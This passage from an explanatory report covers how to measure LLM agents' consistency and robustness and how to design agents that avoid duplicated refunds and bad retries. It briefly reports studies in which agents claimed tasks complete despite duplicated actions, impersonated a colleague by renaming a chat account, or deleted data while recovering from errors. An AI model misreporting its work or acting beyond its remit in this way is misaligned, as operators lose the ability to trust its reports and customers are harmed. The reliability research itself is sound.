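The earlier average was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which is still useful to know. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, which appears to use the earlier formula, 12 agents scored between 0.52 and 0.72, so each agent had mixed results on 28% to 48% of the questions.

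The corrected score is biased upward. A task whose outcome is a coin flip should score 0, but five flips cannot split evenly. Weighting the scores in the table by their probabilities gives an expected score of 0.0625 × 1 + 0.3125 × 0.36 + 0.625 × 0.04, or 0.2. In general, the expected score of a coin flip is $1/K$, so with three runs it would be 0.33. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable. Multiplying $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ by $K/(K-1)$ before subtracting would remove the bias, but some tasks would then have negative scores.

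Two pages of the dashboard show what the score leaves out. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give accuracies of 60.3% and 20.5%. These equal 47 and 16 successes in 78 runs, which fits three runs of each of the 26 tasks and not the five that the paper describes. On that basis, the other rows of this table follow from the two published scores by arithmetic:

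| | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (published) | 60.3% | 20.5% |
| Outcome consistency (published) | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Tasks with three successes (pass^3) | 12 or 13 of 26 | 1 to 3 of 26 |
| pass^3 divided by accuracy | 0.77 or 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.56 |

The two models have nearly the same outcome consistency because failing a task on every run counts as consistent. An operator can use this measure to check whether the same tasks fail each time. The models are far apart on pass^3, which is what a customer cares about.

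#### Agreement on the route and the cost

The study has two scores for trajectories, and according to Princeton both compare only successful runs. One ignores order and compares how often each kind of action occurs. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each action in two runs and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the score is

$$C_{\text{mix}} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M)}, \qquad D(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_a P_a \log\frac{P_a}{M_a},$$

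averaged over all pairs of runs. The square root, known as the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when both runs have the same mix of actions. The other score compares the order of actions with the same edit-distance formula as Tool Sequence Similarity. If one run looks up the order, then the customer, and then files the return, while another looks up the customer first, the mix score is 1 and the order score is 0.33.

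Resource consistency covers cost, time, the number of model calls and actions, errors and the delay per call. For each of these, the coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, and

$$C_{\text{res}} = e^{-\overline{\text{CV}}},$$

where the bar denotes the average over the resources. GPT-5.2's score of 0.811 on the airline tasks corresponds to a typical spread of about 21% of the mean. The paper says that the calculation includes only successful runs, whereas the methodology page says that it includes all of them. This matters because a failed run may stop early or keep trying until it hits a limit. Time and delay also depend on how busy the provider's servers are, so a low score need not be the agent's doing.

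#### What the scores showed

Over the 26 months between the first and last of these releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability, the mean of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The preprint had covered 14 models, and the researchers' announcement of it, *New Paper*, also reported only modest gains. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Reasoning models were more reliable overall, but not more consistent on τ-bench, where their random sampling may have lowered their scores.

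Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". GPT-5.2 scored 0.857 for the mix of actions and 0.754 for their order. The top agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which had an accuracy of 68.5%, scored 0.89 for mix and 0.75 for order. The two scales are not directly comparable. For example, adding a single profile lookup to a two-step return lowers the mix score more than the order score. The gap between the two scores therefore does not by itself measure how unstable the planning is.

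Harder GAIA questions made costs less predictable for most models. They made outcomes less consistent in some cases and more consistent in others, because a model's outcomes become consistent again when it almost always fails.

The study's predictability scores compare outcomes with the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each agent reported after finishing. Newer models estimated their average success rate more accurately, but they were not always better at recognising their own failures. In Princeton's results for the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 for ranking its successes above its failures, where 0.5 is chance. The top GAIA agent scored 0.80. A score of 0.567 is too low for an operator to use the model's confidence to decide which refunds a person should check.

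A language model judge also checked the airline conversations for broken rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The judge found no violation in 95% of GPT-5.2's cases and 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Rabanser and colleagues report this score separately because averaging it with the others could hide rare but serious harm.

### How strong the disturbances were

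Robustness is the accuracy that an agent keeps when conditions change:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the disturbance}}{\text{normal accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

The study computes robustness separately for faults, interface changes and paraphrases. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and interface changes, but their scores for paraphrases varied widely. The nine highest-ranked agents in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* scored between 0.70 and 0.94 for paraphrases, while the top eight in its *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* scored between 0.84 and 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to how much freedom each test allows. A reworded airline request still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, while a reworded GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

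Princeton's *Key Findings* calls it counterintuitive that agents withstand real technical failures but not a change of wording. The fault-injection protocol removes much of the mystery. With a probability of 20% per call, the software picks one of seven faults:

| Fault | Share of injected faults |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 30% |
| Internal server error | 25% |
| Rate limit | 20% |
| Network failure | 15% |
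| Incomplete data | 5% |
| Malformed response | 3% |
| Empty response | 2% |

In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool then makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees the fault. These succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases. The agent therefore encounters a fault in about 2.1% of its calls, not 20%, and has an 81% chance of seeing none in a run of ten calls. Nine tenths of the faults are also loud ones, which agents usually notice. The high scores show that agents with a good retry layer cope with occasional error messages, but they are little evidence of how well agents handle frequent or silent faults on their own.

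Injecting faults at random per call also makes the test harder for agents that make more calls. At a fault rate of 2.1% per call, an agent that makes five calls has a 10% chance of encountering a fault, and one that makes 40 has a 57% chance. A fixed plan of faults, like the one in *ToolMisuseBench*, avoids this. *ReliabilityBench* applies both faults and rewordings at graded strengths, which shows where performance begins to fall instead of giving a single pass or fail.

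The main results used medium-strength interface changes. The software renamed fields such as `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, turned 14:00 into 2:00 PM and wrapped responses in an extra layer, then translated the agent's calls back so that the tools worked as before. A severe setting, with abbreviations such as `flt_no` and flattened records, exists but was not used in the main results. Passing the medium test shows only that a model can read a familiar record in a slightly different style, a much easier task than handling a redesigned API.

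For the paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and self-corrections. On τ-bench, the simulated customer was also told to keep this style in later messages. Rewording can accidentally change the task. In one GAIA example, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower, and one of the published paraphrases mentions France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In an example from a stronger setting, three checked bags become three bags that the traveller has "with me", which could mean hand luggage. Someone therefore has to read the paraphrases before treating a changed answer as sensitivity to wording.

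The samples are also small. GPT-5.2's scores of 0.894 for interface changes and 0.872 for paraphrases would correspond to five and six fewer successes in 78 runs. A difference of six successes is about one standard error for two independent sets of that size, so chance could easily produce it. Claude 3 Haiku's score of 0.938 for interface changes corresponds to one fewer success. Capping scores at 1 also biases them slightly downward, because it discards chance gains under disturbance that would push a score above 1 but keeps chance losses.

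### Whether better models make these measures unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when a model never fails and is therefore perfectly consistent. Models still fall short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, researchers keep writing harder tests, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different patterns.

Average accuracy limits the possible values of pass^k. For a given accuracy, pass^8 is lowest when every task has the same success probability and highest when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. It can lie anywhere from 2% to 60% at 60% accuracy, from 43% to 90% at 90%, and from 92% to 99% at 99%. An operator can therefore predict repeated success from accuracy more closely as accuracy approaches 100%, but the range also depends on the number of repetitions. Over 1,000 runs of each task, an agent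 with 99% accuracy could succeed every time on 99% of tasks or on practically none. A busy service therefore still needs to measure repeated success separately at accuracies where an occasional user no longer does.

Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their framework can weight its parts differently or leave some out, and can treat agreement between trajectories as a diagnostic instead of a requirement. This is reasonable for an organisation that sets its weights before testing. But it makes overall scores hard to compare between organisations, and a seller who chose the weights after testing could improve almost any agent's score.

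### Finding out what is varying

Variation across repeated runs can come from the agent, the simulated customer, the tools or the judge that grades the result. To measure how much one of these contributes, a tester has to hold the others constant.

Tool behavior is easiest to hold constant in a simulation. In MM-ToolSandBox, by Ma and colleagues, each scenario specifies the initial state of the simulated apps and the changes that a correct run should make. Every run can start from the same snapshot, and a program compares the final state with the expected one. For live services, a tester can record the responses and play them back, but this fails when the agent makes a call that wasn't recorded. A deterministic simulator can respond to new calls as well.

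The simulated customer is harder to hold constant. Yao and colleagues note that the instructions and database stay the same between τ-bench runs, while language models generate both the agent's and the customer's messages by sampling. The simulated customer's mistakes may therefore have caused some of the failures that lowered GPT-4o's pass^8 to 25%. Replaying a customer's saved messages works only until the agent asks a question they don't answer. A practical alternative is to check the customer's behaviour. Ma and colleagues use a separate judge to assess whether the simulated user acted coherently. For *VitaBench* (2025), a test of agents in everyday service tasks, two people checked 100 conversations for invented facts and departures from the instructions.

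#### Noise from the judge

A comparison of database states gives the same verdict every time, but a language model that grades a conversation may not. To isolate this noise, the tester saves a set of trajectories and has the judge grade each one several times without rerunning the agent. Any disagreement must then come from the judge or the server on which it runs. If $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between the agent's runs and $\sigma_J^2$ the variance between verdicts on the same run, ordinary testing with one verdict per run shows

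$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_J^2.$$

Suppose repeated runs of a task have a variance of 0.10, and repeated grading of the saved runs has a variance $\sigma_J^2$ of 0.03. The agent then accounts for the remaining 0.07. Averaging $m$ verdicts per run would reduce the judge's contribution to $\sigma_J^2/m$.

Judge noise distorts pass^k far more than it distorts an average score. *VitaBench* reports that its evaluator has 95% task-level accuracy. Suppose an agent succeeds every time, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of its runs at random. The average score falls to 95%, but the measured pass^8 falls to $0.95^8$, or 66%, making the agent look unstable when it is not. If the judge instead always fails the same 5% of tasks, pass^8 stays at 95%, and regrading the same trajectories shows no disagreement. Finding such errors requires a human check or a comparison of states. MM-ToolSandBox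 has both a state check and a language-model judge, so a search for these errors could start with cases where the two disagree.

#### Changing one thing at a time

Once the measuring apparatus is under control, a tester can vary a single factor. Ma and colleagues provide tool sets of 511, 276, 165 and 30 tools for the same framework, so a tester can change only the size of the catalogue. They also found scenarios about 20 points harder when all the images arrived at the start than when they arrived during the conversation. Timing explains that gap only if the scenarios are otherwise equally difficult. Running each scenario in both forms would show whether timing is the cause.

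Every such comparison needs repeated runs of the unchanged version as well. Suppose one wording of a refund request succeeds with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$. Two runs with different wordings disagree more often than two runs with the same wording, averaged over both wordings, but only by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\text{·}\,2\left[p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)\right] - \left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right] = (p_1-p_2)^2.$$

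If one wording succeeds 60% of the time and another 45%, two runs disagree 48.75% of the time on average when they use the same wording and 51% of the time when they use different wordings. Counting changed answers would hardly reveal the effect of wording. Comparing the success rates is the better test because they differ by 15 points.

Changing one factor at a time misses effects that appear only when factors combine. An agent may handle a vague request or a timeout alone but fail when both occur together. *ReliabilityBench* therefore combines repeated runs, graded rewordings and graded faults in one reliability surface, a function of all three. Testing even two levels each of rewording and fault takes four sets of repeated runs, so most studies run fewer.

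### Steady averages over unsteady tasks

An average score can hide nearly all the instability that these methods are meant to detect. Suppose an agent takes the 165 GAIA questions twice. It has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 questions right, and its results on the other 125 never change. On average, 20 results change between the two runs, about ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. These changes mostly cancel out, so the two totals typically differ by only four or five questions, or about 2.7 percentage points. This happened in the traffic test by Xin and colleagues, where dozens of answers changed but the score stayed almost constant.

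The robustness ratio also misses changes in which tasks an agent solves. An agent that solves 13 of the 26 airline tasks with the original wording and the other 13 with a paraphrase gets a perfect 1. Testers can detect these changes by comparing results task by task, with enough repeats to know which results would have changed even without the paraphrase.

### How many runs and how many tasks

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence about an agent's general ability, because if the task is unusually hard for the agent, all the runs will tend to fail. One sound way to compute a confidence interval is therefore to average the runs of each task first and treat the $T$ tasks as the sample. The standard error is then $s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task averages. Another way is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping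 all the runs of a task together, and measures how much the overall average varies.

The difference is large for GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. Treating its 78 runs as independent gives a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% interval from 49% to 71%. Treating the 26 tasks as the sample gives a standard error of 8.7 points and an interval from 42% to 78%. If the only question is how well the model does on these 26 tasks, the variation between tasks doesn't matter, and the standard error is 3.1 points. More runs of the same tasks would shrink the 3.1 towards zero but would barely change the 8.7.

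The consistency scores are just as uncertain. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency has a standard error of about 0.07, and it differs from Claude 3 Haiku's by one mixed task. Rabanser and colleagues base their finding of slow progress on the pattern across 15 models and on the larger GAIA set. The airline tasks alone could not show whether one model is more consistent than another.

#### Comparing two agents

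In a paired comparison, both agents do the same tasks, and the tester calculates the difference in success rate for each task before averaging. Tasks that are hard for both agents then cancel out instead of adding noise. The number of tasks needed to detect an average difference $\delta$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$T = \frac{7.84}{\delta^2}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{w_1 + w_2}{K}\right).$$

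Here $\sigma_d^2$ is how much the true difference between the agents varies from task to task, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the agents' average variances between runs of the same task, and $K$ is the number of runs per task. GPT-5.2's results imply a $w$ of about 0.08. If both agents have that value, and $\sigma_d^2$ is 0.02, detecting a difference of 5 points takes:

| Runs per task | Tasks | Total runs per agent |
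|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 565 |
| 3 | 230 | 690 |
| 5 | 163 | 815 |
| 10 | 113 | 1,130 |

When tasks are plentiful, the most efficient way to compare two averages is to run many tasks once each. Repeating runs helps when good tasks are scarce, but under these assumptions, no number of runs would be enough with fewer than 63 tasks. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, a tester could expect to detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Many published differences between models are smaller than that, and nearly a quarter of single runs ranked one pairing in ReasonBENCH in the wrong order.

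Measuring instability requires repeated runs, with at least two per task for any consistency score and at least $k$ per task for pass^k. Estimating the failure rate on a single task precisely takes many more. Five successes in five runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%.

A pilot study can help to choose the number of repeats. *VitaBench* ran its tests 32 times, then drew groups of $k$ runs, for $k$ from 1 to 20, and measured how far each group's average lay from the average of all 32. The method is simple and needs no assumptions about the agent, but it flatters large groups, because the runs in a group also belong to the 32. If the variance between runs is $s^2$, the measured squared error is on average

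$$\frac{s^2}{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{32}\right),$$

whereas the squared error against the agent's true average is $s^2/k$. At $k = 4$, the method captures 87.5% of the true squared error, and at $k = 20$ only 37.5%. A tester who divides the result by $1-k/32$ gets an honest figure. If single runs of the whole test have a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, bringing the standard error down to 1 point takes nine runs.

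## Designing agents that tolerate unstable steps

Suppose the shop's payment service refunds $54.04 to Davis's credit card, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent gets only a timeout. If it repeats the call, the service refunds her twice, but if it gives up, it may tell her that the refund failed.

Engineers of distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines exchange messages, have long had this problem and usually handle it with an idempotency key. The caller attaches a unique label to the request, and the service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. The agent can then repeat the call until it gets an answer, and Davis still receives only one refund.

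This works only if the service claims the key in a single indivisible step, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, because two of its servers may receive the same request at once. The service also has to keep the key long enough to recognize a late repeat. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a repeat as a new request. Chargebee, a billing service, keeps them for 30 minutes. An agent that waits overnight for a customer's reply can easily outlast the 30-minute window and sometimes the 24-hour one. Services may also store failures. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that if a request fails after execution has begun, repeating it with the same key returns the same error, so a corrected request needs a new key.

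### When the model rewrites the call

A conventional program that retries a request sends the same one again. An agent may have its model regenerate the call, and the new call can differ from the old one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that transferred money through a simulated bank. The bank recognised repeated requests by a reference number, which the agent made up. After a transfer was complete, software restored the agent to a point just before it. The agent then made up a new number, so the bank paid again. This happened in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of 10 without one.

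Other arguments can also cause trouble. Suppose the refund call includes a reason, and the model writes "wrong colour" the first time and "colour not as expected" the second. If the key is a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the arguments, the new wording produces a new key and Davis gets two refunds. If the agent keeps the old key, a service like Stripe detects that the arguments differ and returns an error. This is much better than refunding Davis twice, but someone then has to sort out the refund.

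The safer approach is to derive the key from the intended action. For the bottle, the application could combine the word "refund", the order number, the item number and the number of the return request, and save this key before the first attempt. The key should leave out the reason, the time of the call and the amount. Leaving out the amount means that a retry with a different amount causes a visible conflict instead of a second payment. A key that contained only the customer's number would merge the bottle's refund with a legitimate one for the pet bed. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool declares which of its inputs form the key. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns against relying on the call numbers that agent frameworks issue, because some frameworks issue a new number when they run a call again.

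How much this matters depends on how often agents repeat work after a failure. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents act by writing short programs. The study looked for programs that crashed after some of their changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did further harm. After weighting the sample, the estimated rate was 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). The agent duplicated something in 20 of the 30 cases, deleted existing data in four, and made a new wrong change in six, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. Nearly all the cases come from the shopping app, and few from models released in 2026.

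Trofimov and Novikov then tested two sources for the keys. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, the model supplied the keys. Harmful recoveries hardly changed, from six to five, because the model gave the same operation a new key each time. They also calculated that keys derived by software from the calls' arguments would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases, those keys would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a cart may need to add the same product again, with the same arguments. *UndoBench* (2026), by contrast, tests keys based on the assumption that identical calls within a task always mean the same action. None of these keys can catch an action that is wrong the first time.

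Even a model that can reuse a valid key may pick the wrong one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) presented models with a timeout and a valid key, and told them the service would honour the key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when the prompt showed no other. When the prompt also listed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid one in only 10 of 40 decisions. With the same invalid string labelled "Alternative key string", it reused the valid key in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. If the application stores the key and attaches it to every attempt, the model doesn't have to choose a key, so the label has no effect.

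### Looking before retrying

Many services do not accept keys, but an agent can still check whether the refund exists before it tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compares plain retries with software around the tools that uses both this check and keys. At the highest fault rate, the software reduced the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Success on the first task rose from 64% to 100%. The success measure was lenient, though, and must have counted some runs with duplicates as successes, because the 64% success rate and 72% duplicate rate for plain retries add up to more than 100%. The experiment used one small model and 25 runs per condition.

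In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how often agents duplicate requests, using nine recent models, six simulated services and 25,930 runs, and compared the results with a hidden record of everything the services did. When the service had carried out a request and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the request in 0.5% of cases, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was merely slow, they duplicated it in 56% of cases.

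Checking for a completed action before retrying can fail to prevent duplicates when the original request is slow. Suppose a refund request times out but is still on its way. Ten seconds later the agent looks for a refund, finds none and sends another request, which succeeds. The original arrives 90 seconds after it was sent, and the service pays again. Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. Until the slow request arrives, the agent sees the same thing it would see if the request had been lost, so any agent that eventually retries a lost request will also retry a slow one.

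Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. With delays that ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got 84% right, and runs took 50 minutes on average. Having software attach a key to every call got 94% right in a minute and a half.

The next table shows the combined share of runs with duplicates for four models with no added software. Normally, only the billing service and one social network in Li's test accepted keys.

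| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out, confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Carried out, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Carried out late | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half finished, then a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 7% |

The models attached keys in 98% of these runs without being told to. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from runs where the first attempt had no key, and two came from agents that changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1". Li added this part of the study after registering the original plan, and the services were simulated, but the effect is large and has a clear mechanism. Li also found that in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed,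 so an operator cannot rely on the agent's report.

### Limits on calls, and ways back

Keys and checks prevent repeated effects. Several other standard measures limit the damage from slow, failing or wrong calls:

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The agent stops waiting after a set time | That the service stops working on the request |
| Bounded retries | A limited number of attempts, spread over time | Success, if the fault outlasts the last attempt |
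| Circuit breaker | A pause in calls to a failing service | A result for customers who need that service |
| Argument validation | Calls that break a written rule never run | That a permitted call is the intended one |
| Compensating action | If it succeeds, a return to an acceptable state | That the original action had no consequences in the meantime |

Agents usually wait longer before each retry, for example one, two and then four seconds, plus a small random amount so that many agents don't all retry at the same moment. If each attempt fails independently 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. But retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. With four attempts in the network library, four in the tool's software and four by the agent, one failing step can cause 64 calls. Only one layer should therefore retry,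 and it must be able to determine whether repeating a call is safe. In Li's test, a network layer that silently retried every timeout and server error cut the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%.

Agents also need two kinds of retry. After a dropped connection, the application should resend the saved call. After an error such as "unknown item number", the model has to produce a different call, because the old one will fail every time.

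A circuit breaker blocks calls to a service after repeated failures, for example for 30 seconds after five in a row, then lets one call through as a test. It should count only failures caused by the service, because otherwise one agent sending malformed calls could block every other agent's calls too. The system should also tell the model that the tool is unavailable, or the model may keep rewording a valid call. Pan and colleagues recommend controls including circuit breakers, validators and escalation to people, but give no measurements of how much these help.

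Argument validation starts with the form of a call, such as whether the item number is a number. The most important checks compare the call with the shop's records to confirm that the order belongs to Davis, that it included the bottle, and that the amount is no more than she paid. Her credit card and gift card would both pass these checks, so validation cannot confirm that the call uses the credit card she asked for unless the application has recorded her choice. Some experimental evidence supports checking permissions in this way. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected 100 actions with invalid authority into a simulated ticket system. All of them took effect without a check and none did with one, and the check did not slow the system down.

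Validation can also compare a call with what the system has already done. *Mnemosyne* (2026) illustrates its design with a hypothetical example, not a test result, in which an agent tries to pay a $250 hotel deposit twice and gives the payment company a new key the second time. The software rejects the second call, regardless of the key, because it refers to a deposit that is already paid.

Compensating actions undo completed steps in tasks that span several services. Suppose Davis wants to exchange her bottle, so the agent refunds her card, orders a replacement and emails her. No single database transaction covers a bank, a warehouse and a mail server, so engineers write a compensating action for each step that can be reversed. If the warehouse has no bottles left, the software charges the card again. A sequence of steps built this way is called a saga. Compensating actions can also fail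 or time out, so they need their own idempotency keys. The email can't be reversed, which is a good reason to send it last.

Reversing a step does not erase the effects it had before the reversal. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. The software must also determine which steps took effect before it can reverse them, and an agent that guesses can make things worse. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart of items that were there before it started.

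### Resuming without making a new plan

If a server crashes halfway through a run, the simplest recovery is to start again, but this repeats more work as runs grow longer. If each call has a 1% chance of crashing the run, completing a 200-call run takes about 646 calls on average with restarts from the beginning, compared with 202 if each failed call can be repeated alone. After a restart, the model also has to generate a new plan, which may not fit the actions already carried out under the first one.

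A checkpoint saves the agent's state so it can resume from there. But the agent must regenerate everything after the checkpoint, which is how Zheng and colleagues' agent paid twice. Deterministic kernels would not reliably prevent this, because the restored agent may run on a newer model or see a new error message.

Durable execution goes further and records the result of every step. Engineers at Abnormal, an email security company, describe their own move to it. One of their agents investigates suspicious emails. At first, each investigation was a single message in Kafka, a system that delivers jobs to programs. If a run failed, Kafka's retry queue delivered the job again and the whole run started over. This worked when investigations needed only a few model calls, but as models improved, the investigations grew longer and each restart repeated more calls. Each team also had to write its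 own recovery code.

Abnormal moved its agents to Temporal, a durable execution system that separates a program into a workflow and activities. The workflow is the code that decides what to do next, and it must always make the same decisions from the same recorded results. Activities handle everything that touches the outside world, including calls to the model. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the start but supplies the recorded result of each completed activity, so the run keeps the model's earlier choices and continues from the first unfinished activity. Abnormal's engineers say this made recovery cheaper and simpler, but they publish no failure rates or costs from before and after the move.

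A refund can still be repeated if the agent's server crashes after the payment service refunds Davis but before the result is recorded, because the activity looks unfinished and Temporal may run it again. Abnormal's engineers therefore note that such actions may need idempotency keys. Xu tested this kind of failure by crashing a simulated agent runtime around its actions. The full system kept a durable record of actions, used idempotency keys and checked the target after each crash. In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, it never repeated an effect, while each of the simpler systems repeated effects 117 times.

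Removing parts of the full system showed that a system can avoid duplicates and still fail to recover. Without the check of the target, Xu's system made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed an effect, it could not tell whether the action had happened. Without the record of actions, it recovered in 200 of 300 tests instead of all 300. The full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. All the tests replayed saved model responses, so they did not cover calls that a model rewrites.

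Replay lets a run recover from a crash, but it also restores any bad plan the agent was following. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. According to the annotations, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question, but instead renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", wrote to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

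When a plan is bad, the agent needs to make a deliberate new attempt. *AgentRewind*, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), saves the agent's context and working environment together, so that they still match when the agent returns to an earlier point, and carries lessons from the failed attempt into the next one. The developers report higher task success than the methods they compared it with. Rewinding works for files in a sandbox, but it can't undo a refund that has reached the bank, so the refund has to stay in the record and the new plan has to start from it.

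### What a majority vote adds

Another way to deal with unstable steps is to run them several times and take the most common answer. If three independent runs are each right with probability 0.8, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

Voting thus cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the runs always agree, the vote is worth no more than a single run and accuracy stays at 80%. In between, suppose that with probability $\rho$ all three runs share one outcome, and otherwise they are independent. Accuracy is then $0.896 - 0.096\rho$, or 84.8% at $\rho = 0.5$. Adding more runs helps little when they are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated ones are worth:

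$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, ten votes are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than two.

Separate runs of one model are correlated even if their random draws are independent, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose an agent is always right on 70% of refund requests and right a third of the time on the rest, which also averages 80%. On the hard requests, a majority of three is right only 26% of the time, so voting lowers the overall accuracy to 77.8%. Voting makes the agent give its usual answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct. In the computer-use test of GPT-6 Astra described earlier, 48 of 50 tasks had the same outcome in all five runs, so voting could have improved almost nothing.

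Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. In mathematics, ten runs that make different mistakes may produce ten different wrong numbers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. A decision to approve or deny a refund has only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which voting raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, but it also cites later work in which the gain shrank as the model improved.

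Using different models reduces the correlation less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models on questions about images, weighted voting beat the best model by only 0.41 points. On some questions that the best model got right, related models with the same error outvoted it. A user who doesn't know which model is best might still gain from a vote.

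Three runs cost three times as much as one. An application can reduce the cost by starting with two runs and adding a third only if they disagree, which gives the same result and takes 2.32 runs on average in the 80% example. The application has to take the vote before acting, because three agents that each complete the task will pay Davis three times. Each run should only propose a call. The application should then compare the order, item, amount and account in the proposed calls, ignoring differences in wording, and execute the winning call once.

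If a program can check the answer, checking works better than voting. Suppose an agent has up to three independent attempts, each with an 80% chance of success, and stops when a perfect check passes. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and it makes 1.24 attempts on average.

### Ordinary code and human confirmation

A step belongs in ordinary code if someone can write down exactly what it should do. For Davis's return, code can look up the price, apply the return deadline, build the idempotency key and refuse to pay until she has agreed. That leaves the model to work out from her messages that she wants to return the bottle and have the money back on her credit card. Code can still contain mistakes, but it makes the same decision for every customer in the same position. On the number puzzles in ReasonBENCH, replacing a model's estimate with an exact check raised scores and reduced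 variation, which is evidence that moving a step into code can help.

Asking a person makes sense when an action is costly, hard to reverse and impossible to check automatically. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time and a review costs $2, reviewing pays for itself on refunds above $100, provided that the reviewer catches every error. Disagreement between runs can help choose which cases to review. With three independent runs that are each 80% accurate, all three agree on 52% of requests and are right on 98.5% of those, while a person would handle the other 48%. If the runs are fully correlated, they never disagree, so every error goes through.

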